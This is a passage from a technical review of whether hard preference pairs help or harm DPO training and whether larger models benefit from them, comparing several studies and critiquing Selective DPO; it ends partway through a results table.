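The mislabelled pair's validation loss would depend on what the model learns from the rest of the data. Suppose training on the other half of the dataset makes the model favour "No answer" even more, giving a DPO margin of −1. The loss is then 1.31, and the pair looks hard. If ArmoRM often makes the same mistake, the model may instead learn from the other half to give confident answers to unanswerable questions. A margin of +1 gives a loss of 0.31, and the pair looks easy. Validation loss can therefore reveal a random labelling error but may not reveal one that the labeller makes consistently.

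### Why difficulty affects learning

The full DPO gradient for a pair with implicit margin $m$ combines the weight $\sigma(-m)$, described earlier, with a term for the two responses:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\, g(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\, g(y_l)\big]$$

Here $g(y)$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. The weight is about 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.50 at 0 and 0.88 at −2. Other things being equal, a pair at −2 influences the model about seven times as strongly as a pair at 2.

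In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, partway through training, the model has learned 80, which have a margin of 2. Another 10 are subtle but correct and have a margin of 0, and the last 10 are mislabelled and have a margin of −2. If the bracket in the formula has the same size for every pair, the 10 mislabelled pairs supply 38% of the total pull, the 10 subtle ones 21%, and the 80 learned ones only 41%. A rule that keeps the pairs with the largest weights would therefore select the mislabelled pairs first.

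However, when the two responses are nearly identical, the gradients in the bracket mostly cancel, so a subtle pair can have a large weight and still change the model little. A small $\beta$ also keeps margins small. In Gao and colleagues' setup, a pair that has just passed the threshold for being learned still has a weight of 0.40, not much below its initial 0.50.

A large update from a pair is useful if the pair's label is right. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of DPO that always trains on the pair whose current margin is furthest from its correct value. This method reaches the same error in less than half as many steps as picking pairs at random, and in their simulations random picking took about six times as many. But the proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that the model can adjust its score for each response separately. Real data contain wrong labels,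 and a real model's scores depend on shared weights, so adjusting one score can change others. The capacity hypothesis concerns the shared weights, but wrong labels could make hard pairs harmful at any model size.

### Four studies with different advice

Each row compares the selected data with a baseline from the same study. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except in Lin and colleagues' row, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses. Because the judges and baselines differ, scores should be compared only within a row.

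| Study | Measure | Pairs favoured | Models and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit margin from another model | Smallest 10% | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 19.2%, against 18.1% for a random 10% (means over four datasets) |
| Lin and colleagues | Absolute external margin | Largest 40–60% | OpenLLaMA-3B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, RLHF | 69.9%, 89.8% and 75.0%, against 61.5%, 80.5% and 68.8% for the best random share |
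| Huang and colleagues | Absolute external margin minus absolute implicit margin | Largest 40% | Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 2.5 and 6.2 points above a random 40% |
| Pang and colleagues | AI rating gap | Larger gaps for DPO, smallest 12% for SFT | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B | 14.4% and 7.7%, against 9.4% and 5.1% for DPO on all pairs |

#### Small implicit margins

Qi and colleagues justify their selection rule by the weight each pair receives in the gradient. Among pairs with margins of zero or more, those closest to zero have the largest weight and the most uncertain outcome. They set negative margins aside as undesirable, but their rule sorts pairs by signed margin, so it selects the most negative ones first. If the selecting model disagrees with about a quarter of the labels in UltraFeedback-binarized, as general-purpose reward models do, the "hardest" 10% of that dataset consists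 entirely of pairs whose labels it disagrees with. The argument also uses the selecting model's margins, whereas every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5 in the model being trained.

The selected pairs beat random ones on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each lead is smaller than its standard error from sampling prompts, which is about 1.4 points if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Four leads in the same direction are still some evidence for the selection rule. However, difficulty explains little of the main result, that 10% of the data can match the full datasets, because a random 10% averaged 18.1% and the full datasets averaged 18.3%.

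The rule had a larger effect on reward models, which Qi and colleagues built from Gemma-2-2B. Training on the hard 10% of pairs gave an average RewardBench accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 71.2% for a random 10% and 74.4% for all the data. On one dataset, replacing the model that selected the pairs with a 2B Gemma or a different 8B Llama lowered accuracy by only about a point. Qi and colleagues sum their margins over tokens, which could favour long responses, but choosing the longest pairs did much worse.

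#### Large external margins

Lin and colleagues note that most datasets label each pair only once. If 60% of people would prefer the first response, it is still recorded as the certain winner. They conclude that training on pairs with large and similar margins brings the loss closer to what it would be with the true probabilities.

Their derivation has a gap. For one pair, the difference between the two losses is $(1-p)\,|\Delta|$, where $p$ is the true probability that people prefer the chosen response and $\Delta$ is the reward margin. They average $1-p$ and $|\Delta|$ separately, which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated, but $p$ is usually higher when the margin is larger. With an accurate reward model, the difference is zero for a tied pair, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then shrinks. The argument works better with gradients, because the error in the gradient with respect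 to the margin is $1-p$, which is 0.4 for a 60–40 pair and 0.05 for a 95–5 pair. Large-margin pairs therefore do distort training less, though the model may also learn less from them.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the derivation. Lin and colleagues ranked HH-RLHF pairs by margin, trained reward models on different shares of them and then ran RLHF with each. The best selected share beat the full dataset by 5 to 11 points in all three models. With 512 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points or less. Choosing the best of several shares somewhat inflates its result, but this is also true of the random shares, which it beat by 6 to 9 points.

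#### Combining the two margins

Huang and colleagues point out that these two rules can conflict on the same pair. One of their examples has an external margin of 6.9 and an implicit margin of 6.3, so a rule favouring large external margins keeps it and a rule favouring small implicit margins drops it. Their own measure, alignment potential, subtracts the absolute implicit margin from the absolute external one. For this pair it is only 0.6, because the model already separates the two responses almost as widely as the external reward does.

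A pair therefore has high alignment potential when a judge's scores for the two responses differ clearly and the model's don't yet. The absolute values are meant to screen out suspicious labels. Without them, the Zulu pair would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed more often with the labels of pairs selected using the absolute values.

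Huang and colleagues found that choosing pairs by either margin alone also beat random selection, so favoring large external margins doesn't conflict with favoring small implicit ones. Alignment potential did best in their tests, but unlike the simpler rules, it has the advantage of an adjustable constant that sets how much the implicit margin counts. They used different values of the constant for different datasets.

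#### Hard pairs with a different loss

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into easy, medium and hard groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell steadily from the easy group to the hard one. Their method, MixDPO, trains on the easier pairs with DPO and then uses SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 hard pairs, those with gaps below 0.5, instead of discarding them.

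The gain in the table is large for Llama-3-8B, but it depends on the threshold and the benchmark. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 cut the win rate to 3.8%, about the same as the SFT model's. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO, at 16.6% versus 20.4%.

These results show that the chosen responses in hard pairs can be useful, but not that the preferences are, because the SFT stage ignores the rejected responses. Part of the benefit may also come from style, since Pang and colleagues credit the SFT stage with counteracting DPO's tendency towards overly long answers, and their main measure corrects for length.

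### Explanations other than model size

#### Definitions

Different definitions can explain some of the conflict. Both Lin's rule and Qi's rule would keep a pair with a large external margin and a small implicit one. However, Pang and colleagues report that in UltraFeedback, rating gaps broadly match reward-model margins and validation losses in which pairs they classify as easy. The different measures may therefore select many of the same pairs.

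They also tried MixDPO with other measures of difficulty. The win rate was 14.4% with the original ratings, 7.1% with reward-model margins, and 8.8% with the distance between the two responses' embeddings. The two alternative runs also used a learning rate ten times lower than the main one, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

Some conflicts remain even when the definitions of difficulty nearly match. Gao and colleagues discard pairs with high validation loss, while Qi and colleagues seek out pairs with low implicit margins, which are much the same kind of pair. Lin and colleagues also tested the absolute implicit margin, using DPO on Llama-2-7B. Keeping the 60% of pairs with the largest margins gave a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 66.8% for the full data.

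The results conflict most on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest external margins, their reward models fell below 50% accuracy. Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins and reached 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for random pairs. The two groups used different measures, base models and tests, and neither tried the other's selection rule.

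The share of data kept may matter as well. Qi and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method as a baseline at the same 10% budget, where it averaged 17.2%, below random selection. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too few easy pairs also hurts. The easiest 10% could be too easy even if the hardest half does harm. Qi and colleagues' description of the method also mentions reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the published version.

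#### Wrong and arbitrary labels

Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Each group has only about 100 pairs, so the second figure is consistent with chance. If the labels are that unreliable, small-margin pairs would be poor training data for a model of any size.

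Gao and colleagues argue that mislabelling isn't the main problem with the pairs they call hard. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and found that Mistral-7B's performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This is a weak test, because flipping a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong before, 70% would be wrong afterwards.

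A more selective test supports their claim better. On UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that ArmoRM's scores contradicted. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. Training on the easiest half of the data, in order from easy to hard, raised it to 27.1% for Mistral and 24.9% for Llama. Correcting the disputed labels therefore produced only a small part of that gain, although ArmoRM also makes mistakes, as the Zulu pair shows.

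Flipping the labels also can't help when the two responses are equally good, because neither label is right. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs with identical scores. Llama-3-8B ended up slightly below its SFT starting point and Mistral-7B slightly above. The arbitrary labels had little effect, but training on 2,000 pairs is a short run.

#### The training objective

Pang and colleagues suspect that DPO itself handles hard pairs badly. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, which researchers call likelihood displacement. For example, if the chosen response's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's drops by 15, the margin grows by 10, the same as if the chosen one's had risen by 5 and the rejected one's had dropped by 5. The risk is greater when the two responses are similar, because lowering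 the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of much of the text they share.

On Llama-3-8B, Pang and colleagues tested three modified losses and a filter designed to prevent displacement. All four scored between 4.3% and 8.1%, below ordinary DPO at 9.4%. They should have helped if displacement were the main source of harm. Poor tuning could explain why they didn't, but the results still leave little direct evidence for displacement as the cause.

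Their best evidence that the objective matters comes from swapping the hardest tenth of the data with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and SFT on the slightly easier ones. The win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, and the raw win rate from 36.7% to 30.3%. The same data were more useful when SFT trained on the hardest pairs, although the swap also changed the order of training.

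#### Similar sizes, opposite advice

Model size can't explain much of this disagreement, because the studies trained models of similar sizes, mostly 7B to 9B. Qi et al. and Pang et al. both used DPO to train 8B Llama models on 5,000 to 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, but they reached opposite conclusions about the hard pairs. They measured difficulty differently, and Qi et al.'s method beat random selection on that dataset by only 0.9 points, so the different measures and chance could together explain the conflict. Size could also have an effect, but detecting it requires keeping the difficulty measure, labels and training objective fixed while increasing model size, as Gao et al. tried to do with three Qwen-2.5 models.

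## The claim that larger models can use harder pairs

The capacity hypothesis comes mainly from Gao and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They argue that a correctly labelled preference pair can still harm a model because the model lacks the ability to tell the two responses apart. A larger model may have that ability, so the same pair could help it.

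The argument has three premises: the ranking of pairs from easy to hard stays much the same from one training run to the next, training on the hardest pairs lowers a model's performance, and the point in the ranking at which pairs become harmful comes later for models with more capacity. The claim about size depends on the third premise. If the hardest pairs simply had wrong labels, the first two premises could be true while the point at which pairs become harmful stayed the same for every model.

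### A stable order of difficulty

To test whether models learn preference pairs in a stable order, Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback-binarized through 40 training runs. They trained four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data each. For each pair in each run, they recorded the learned step, after which the model reliably prefers the chosen response. The steps ranged from 1 to 948. Pairs that were learned late in one run were mostly learned late in the others too, even when the models came from different families.

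This is good evidence that an order exists, but it doesn't show what causes it. All 40 runs drew their training pairs from the same dataset, so they all learned the same general patterns about which responses are preferred. A run tends to learn a test pair early if the pair fits those patterns and late if it contradicts them. A pair could therefore come late in every run because it is subtle or because it is mislabelled.

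The result also limits how much a pair's difficulty can depend on the model. If 2B and 9B models learn pairs in nearly the same order, one may learn more pairs than the other, but the relative difficulty of the pairs must be similar for both.

### Whether the hardest pairs do harm

For their main experiment, Gao and colleagues ranked the pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k and UltraFeedback-binarized by validation loss, then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each dataset. They trained each model in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, as in ordinary DPO; on all the pairs from easiest to hardest; and on only the easiest 60% of Argilla or 50% of UltraFeedback, in random order. They used three seeds for each arrangement and measured the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with the reward model ArmoRM as the judge.

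On both datasets, all four models did better when trained on the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points overall. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

The design has two strengths. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the random-order runs and reused it for the others, which if anything favours ordinary DPO. They also measured checkpoints throughout each run, so a model trained on 3,500 random pairs can be compared with one trained on 3,500 easy pairs. The extra length of the full run therefore can't fully explain the gap.

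#### Three checks on the cause

Gao and colleagues then used Mistral-7B and the Argilla data to look for causes other than capacity. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent the decline, but flipping would help only if most of those labels were wrong.

The decline may also have come from forgetting. If the hard pairs differ in style or subject from the easy ones, a model that moves from one group to the other might forget what it learned first. To test this, the researchers filled part of every batch with randomly chosen pairs and the rest with pairs in order of difficulty, so that the model kept seeing both kinds. The decline was just as bad. This is evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that the model learns something wrong from the hard pairs.

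They also raised and lowered the learning rate, and neither change reduced the decline or delayed it.

#### Their own hardest examples

Gao and colleagues print three pairs from each of three points in Mistral-7B's ranking of the Argilla data. In the easiest three, the rejected response is gushing baby talk with giggles and emojis, and the model only has to learn to avoid it. The middle three come from around 60% of the way down the list, where performance starts to fall. Their labels are correct, but the tasks require skill. One is to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit number, and another is to translate from Japanese to Filipino. These pairs fit the capacity hypothesis well.

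The hardest pairs do not fit this claim well. One prompt asks for punctuation in a short piece of text about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds the punctuation, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the coast. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is "Yes", and the chosen one is an excited ramble that never picks an option. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that both labels are wrong, and they list mislabelling, a shift in style and complex concepts as reasons this part of the data is so hard.

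Three pairs are too few to show how common such errors are, but they do show that the hardest pairs can reward the gushing style that the easiest ones penalize. A larger model would presumably learn more thoroughly from the easiest pairs to avoid that style, which would make these pairs even harder for it.

#### Too subtle, or the opposite of what the model learned

The DPO loss can help separate these two kinds of hard pair. A model that can't tell the responses apart has an implicit margin near 0 and a loss near 0.69. A loss well above 0.69 means the model has learned from other pairs to prefer the rejected response. When the data are ranked by validation loss, pairs too subtle for the model should therefore sit around 0.69. The pairs with the highest losses are those on which the model has learned the opposite of the label.

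Some of those labels will still be right. For example, a model that has learned to favour long answers will misjudge a pair in which the better answer is short. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and found that response length alone predicted the 1B model's implicit reward much better than it did the larger models'. Larger models may therefore get more out of pairs where length is misleading. This is a plausible mechanism for the capacity hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to wrong labels.

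Gao and colleagues' best evidence that wrong labels aren't the main cause is that flipping only the labels ArmoRM disputed helped very little. Label smoothing, which treats every label as having a 60% chance of being correct, didn't help either. However, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that DPO on several preference datasets gave better results on almost all benchmarks when pairs were dropped if a separately trained reward model contradicted their label. Both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B improved. The paper also reports that humans agree with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time.

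The two findings are compatible. If two responses are about equally good, flipping the label replaces one arbitrary preference with another, while dropping the pair removes the arbitrary preference. Dropping such pairs should help both an 8B model and a 70B model.

Harder pairs seem to cause harm in Gao and colleagues' setup, but not in every setup. Qi and colleagues trained on the pairs with the smallest implicit margins and got slightly better results than with random pairs. The evidence also doesn't establish that the harmful pairs are mostly ones the models were too small to understand.

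### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned their ranking into a training method called Selective DPO. The first step is to measure every pair's validation loss with six models, each trained on a random half of the data. Gao and colleagues call these reference models, but they are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO loss.

The method then sorts the pairs by validation loss and keeps the easiest portion (50% for UltraFeedback). Finally, it trains the original SFT model once on the selected pairs, from easiest to hardest. The code's maintainer on GitHub, glorgao, writes in *Introduction to SelectiveDPO* that the only meaningful change to the standard DPO trainer is reading the pairs in order instead of at random.

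The ranking takes most of the compute. It requires training six models on half the data each, which takes as much compute as three ordinary DPO runs. The final run adds another half, for a total of about 3.5 times the usual amount.

#### The gains

In a summary for general readers, Gao and colleagues say that the method raises win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 points, but these are raw win rates. Corrected for length, the gains are 6.7 points for Llama-3-8B and 12.0 for Mistral-7B. The table also shows results from Pang and colleagues, who ran Selective DPO as a baseline for their own method. Both groups trained their models on UltraFeedback, but Pang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4.1, and their length-controlled scores are much lower, so scores are comparable only within a row.

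| Starting model | Source | Length-controlled win rate: DPO | Selective DPO | Raw win rate: DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gao and colleagues | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gao and colleagues | 18.2 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Pang and colleagues | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Pang and colleagues | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

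In Gao and colleagues' tests, Selective DPO also beat ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 17.0% against 10.4% for Mistral and 24.1% against 15.9% for Llama. It had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO and WPO, two strong variants of DPO.

These comparisons somewhat favour the new method. The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, so another team trained those baselines. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off from their main experiment, which used the same 805 prompts as the final AlpacaEval 2 test but a different judge. Neither advantage seems large enough to explain a 12-point gain.

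Pang and colleagues' re-run is less encouraging. Selective DPO nearly doubled Llama-3-8B's raw win rate but lowered its length-controlled win rate by half a point. Longer answers could explain this pattern. All three differences in the length-controlled rate could be due to chance.

Of two further tests, one had mixed results and the other went worse. On the Argilla data, Llama's length-controlled rate rose from 2.9% to 3.6%, while its raw rate fell from 12.2% to 5.2%. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO's length-controlled rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO. A score that low looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. A team testing its own method also has less reason to tune a baseline carefully, though Pang and colleagues say they did their best to tune theirs for the Qwen and Argilla comparisons.

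#### The cost in mathematics

Gao and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. When Selective DPO kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6%.

They give two reasons for the drop. The cut-off removed many maths problems, which are common among the hard pairs. The benchmark also requires the final answer in a fixed format, and the Mistral model often found the right number but put it in a conversational reply, which was marked wrong. The 14.5% therefore understates the model's ability. It is unclear how much of the loss was due to format and how much to arithmetic.

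The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by 6.1 points for Llama-3-8B, 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B. Gao and colleagues suggest that using a larger model reduces the problem, citing Gemma as an example. But Llama is larger than Qwen and lost more. With only one model per family, these scores also can't separate the effect of size from other differences between families.

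Whether a pair is "harmful" also depends on the skill being tested. Including the pairs between 50% and 60% of the way down Mistral's ranking raised the GSM8K score by 14 points. A cut-off that Gao and colleagues chose with a test of general chat can therefore remove pairs that matter for another skill, and the best fraction of pairs to use depends on the test as well as on the model's size.

### Whether the cut-off moves with size

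The evidence for this premise comes from one experiment. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the same SFT data. They then did ten DPO runs per size on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, with the pairs sorted from easy to hard. For each size, they plotted the win rate against the percentage of the data used and fitted a parabola. The percentage at which the parabola peaks, which they call the sweet spot, averaged 63.7% for the 3B model, 71.2% for the 7B and 81.3% for the 14B.

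The capacity hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the range is narrow. At the batch size of 64 that Gao and colleagues used in their other Argilla runs, a full pass through Argilla's roughly 7,000 pairs takes about 109 training steps, so the three peaks fall at about steps 70, 78 and 89. Going from 3B to 14B moves the peak by only about 19 steps, or 1,200 pairs.

Ten runs per size give some protection against unlucky seeds, but not against problems that affect all ten runs at one size, such as a poor SFT model or an unsuitable learning rate. If such problems determined the three peaks and size had no effect, the peaks would still come out in ascending order one time in six.

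#### Share of data or length of training

Gao and colleagues almost certainly found the best fraction of 64% by measuring each training run at several checkpoints, rather than by training separate models on the easiest 50%, 60%, 70% and so on and picking the best. They report a mean peak for each model size, so each run must have had its own curve, and a single run gives a curve only if it is measured more than once. Their main experiment used checkpoints in the same way.

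In a run like this, the share of data used increases in step with the length of training. By the 80% checkpoint, the model has trained on harder pairs than at the 60% checkpoint, but it has also trained for a third longer. A falling win rate could come from the harder pairs, the extra training or both.

The extra training could plausibly explain why small models peak earlier, because DPO often trains models past their best performance even when the data aren't sorted by difficulty. Rafailov and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far Pythia models moved from their starting points during training. With weak limits on that movement, the 6.9B model often did best after only 25% of the data and then got worse. The 1B model was more prone to this decline. Under the same settings, it moved further and showed signs of getting worse almost immediately. If small Qwen models also decline sooner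 than large ones, their peaks would come earlier even if every pair were equally difficult.

Some of Gao and colleagues' other results count against this explanation. If the decline came from moving too far, a lower learning rate should have delayed it, but for Mistral-7B it didn't. Their 7B to 9B models also did better on easy pairs than on random ones. So the hard pairs probably caused at least part of the decline at those sizes. But these results don't show why the peak came later at 14B than at 3B. Explaining that would require random-order runs at all three sizes, and Gao and colleagues describe them only for the 7B Qwen model.

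A cleaner experiment would train separate models on the easiest 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of pairs at each model size, all for the same number of steps, and compare them with models trained on equally large random subsets. With three seeds, that would take about 90 runs, or slightly fewer because the easiest and random subsets are identical at 100%. Each run would be short, since there are only 7,000 pairs.

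glorgao has published difficulty scores for the four 7B to 9B models but not for the 3B and 14B Qwen models, so anyone re-checking the original result first has to train six reference models at each of those two sizes.

#### The fitted parabola

Fitting a curve smooths out noise, which helps when neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores. But a parabola is symmetric, so scores from early in training can move its peak.

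Suppose two invented models both score 42 after 60% of the data, 40 after 80% and 36 after 100%. They do equally well on the harder pairs, and both do best at 60%. If one scores 36 after 20% of the data and 40 after 40%, the parabola fitted to its scores peaks at 60%. If the other scores 26 and 37 at those points, its parabola peaks at 69%. This shift of nine percentage points is half of the reported difference between the 3B and 14B models, and it comes entirely from the scores on the first 40% of the data, before the harder pairs.

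A large model might start more slowly simply because it is trained with a lower learning rate. Gao and colleagues used lower learning rates for larger models during SFT, from 0.00002 at 3B to 0.000005 at 14B. For DPO on the Argilla data, they list the rate for the 7B Qwen model but not for the other two.

The win-rate scale can have a similar effect. Compressing high scores changes the shape of the curve, and therefore the peak of a fitted parabola, even though it doesn't change which checkpoint is best.

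#### The judge, the training method and the family

ArmoRM scored every answer in the best-fraction experiment. A reward model can score thousands of answers with little compute, which made ten runs per size feasible. However, if hard pairs taught the 14B model a subtle skill that ArmoRM can't detect, the win rate wouldn't rise. The scores also had no correction for length.

Gao and colleagues trained all three models with LoRA, using the same rank (a setting for the size of LoRA's add-on matrices) in all of their analysis runs. At a fixed rank, a larger model has more trainable weights, so the three models differed in how much they could change as well as in how much they had already learned. Selective DPO also beat ordinary DPO when all the weights were trainable, so the benefit of dropping hard pairs doesn't depend on LoRA. But the experiment doesn't show whether the best fraction rises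 with model size under full training.

Using a single family removes many differences between the models, but the result could be specific to Qwen-2.5. The two largest models also differ in size by only a factor of two, and a developer choosing data for a 70B model would have to extrapolate by another factor of five.

#### A simpler reason for the cut-off to move

The best fraction could rise with model size even if larger models are no better at learning from subtle pairs. Suppose, using invented accuracies, that a 3B model trained on half of the data correctly orders 65% of the pairs in the other half, and a 14B model correctly orders 80%. If the pairs were ranked by validation loss, the loss would pass 0.69 about 65% of the way down the 3B model's list and 80% of the way down the 14B model's. Those points are close to the reported best fractions.

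So pairs may start to hurt at about the point where the model disagrees with their labels. The best fraction would then rise with size because larger models predict the labels better. This is still an effect of capacity and would still mean larger models should keep more of the data, but it predicts a different result for very large models. If 15% of the labels are wrong in ways that no model could predict, the best fraction should level off near 85%, however large the model gets. Gao and colleagues could check this by comparing each model's best fraction with the share of its existing validation losses that fall below 0.69.

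### Agreement between sizes on what is easy

Gao and colleagues also asked whether the same pairs are easy for all three Qwen models. They used each model's best fraction as its cut-off, so the easiest 63.7% of pairs count as easy for the 3B model and the easiest 81.3% for the 14B model. They conclude that pairs easy for a smaller model are likely to be easy for a larger one, and that pairs hard for a larger model are likely to be hard for a smaller one.

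These cut-offs produce high agreement on easy pairs even if the two models' rankings are unrelated. Since 81.3% of all pairs are easy for the 14B model, chance alone would make 81.3% of the 3B model's easy pairs easy for the 14B model too, on average. Agreement can't fall below 70.6%, because the two easy groups are too large to overlap any less. Agreement of 85% would therefore be only slightly better than chance.

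Agreement on hard pairs is a more sensitive measure. By chance, 36.3% of the 14B model's hard pairs would also be hard for the 3B model, and the share could range from 0 to 100%. Both measures describe the same overlap, so either can be calculated from the other, and the two conclusions are a single finding. For example, if 90% of the 3B model's easy pairs were also easy for the 14B model, then 66% of the 14B model's hard pairs would also be hard for the 3B model.

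Strong agreement would support the claim that the order is stable. A brief test also supports it, since a 7B model did nearly as well with a 3B model's ranking as with its own. But strong agreement wouldn't show that the cut-off moves, because Gao and colleagues took the cut-offs from the best-fraction experiment before comparing the models. Two identical rankings would agree perfectly with any pair of cut-offs.

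### A similar pattern in maths training

Wrong labels complicate every test of the capacity hypothesis on preference data. They are much less of a concern in maths, where a program can check each answer. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports experiments with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The problems came from MATH, a dataset that grades difficulty from 1 to 5.

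Small models did better without the hardest problems. A 0.5B model reached 21.5% accuracy when trained on difficulty levels 1 to 3 and 18.7% when trained on all five. A 1.5B model reached 38.4% and 36.6%. For a 3B model, which scored about 47%, including the hardest problems made almost no difference. The 0.5B model also did better without them when all of its weights were trainable, so LoRA or a similar method wasn't the cause.

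The harm shrank as the models grew, which fits the capacity hypothesis, although no model was large enough to benefit from the harder problems. But GRPO and DPO treat hard material differently. When a model fails every attempt at a maths problem, all of its answers get the same score, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the model learns nothing from the problem. DPO always has a chosen response to push towards, and it gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets most wrong, so a hard preference pair can have a strong effect on a small model and teach it the wrong thing.

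## Further tests of difficulty against model size

Gao and colleagues found that the best fraction of the data rose from 64% at 3B to 81% at 14B, but wrong labels among the hard pairs could explain part of that result. A cleaner test would use only correctly labeled data.

### Difficulty with correct labels

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues compared easier and harder data for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO. They assumed an oracle reward model, whose scores count as the true quality of each response, and treated a pair as easier when the gap between its two scores was larger. Easier data gave better results in all three, "particularly for smaller base models", and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy.

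These results partly support the capacity hypothesis. Harder pairs did worse even with oracle labels, so wrong labels can't explain the difference. The advantage of easier pairs was also smaller in larger models, as the hypothesis predicts, but easier pairs still did better there. Larger models usually score higher, so some of the shrinkage could come from scores being compressed near the top of the scale.

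Easier pairs also have larger gaps in true reward, so learning them raises the average reward more. Suppose training moves 10% of a model's probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. The average reward rises by 0.3 if the true rewards differ by 3, but by only 0.03 if they differ by 0.3. This holds for a model of any size, so large-gap pairs could be better training data even when no pair is too difficult for the model. Comparing pairs with the same reward gap but different validation losses could separate this effect from that of difficulty.

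The easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat the full dataset. A match is weak evidence about difficulty, because a random 10% also did about as well as the full data in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The cases where the easiest 20% did better are more informative, because adding the remaining 80% lowered the result. Redundancy alone wouldn't lower it, although longer training might.

### Hard prompts and hard comparisons

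A prompt can be hard to answer even when the two responses in its preference pair are easy to compare. In an invented example, a reward model scores five responses to each of two prompts. Responses to a request for a difficult proof score −9, −8, −8, −7 and 2, while responses to a request for a birthday greeting score 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.8. The proof is the harder prompt, with a mean score of −6 against 7.4. But if the best and worst responses form the preference pair, the proof responses are easier to compare, because their scores differ by 11 and the greeting scores by only 0.8.

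Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, study hard prompts in self-play preference training, where the model writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model picks the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Xiao and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked the prompts by mean reward and called those with the lowest means the hardest. For a sample of 800 prompts, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the reward ranking on which quarter a prompt belonged in more than 85% of the time.

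The ranking depends about as much on the reward model as on the model that writes the responses. When Xiao and colleagues changed the model that writes the responses, the old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.68, and the hardest quarters of the two rankings shared just over 9,000 prompts, or about 59%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. When they changed the reward model instead, the rank correlation was 0.72.

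They trained each model on the hardest quarter, and separately on three random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the three easier runs averaged.

| Starting model | Answer length before training (characters) | Win rate before | After hardest quarter | After easier prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
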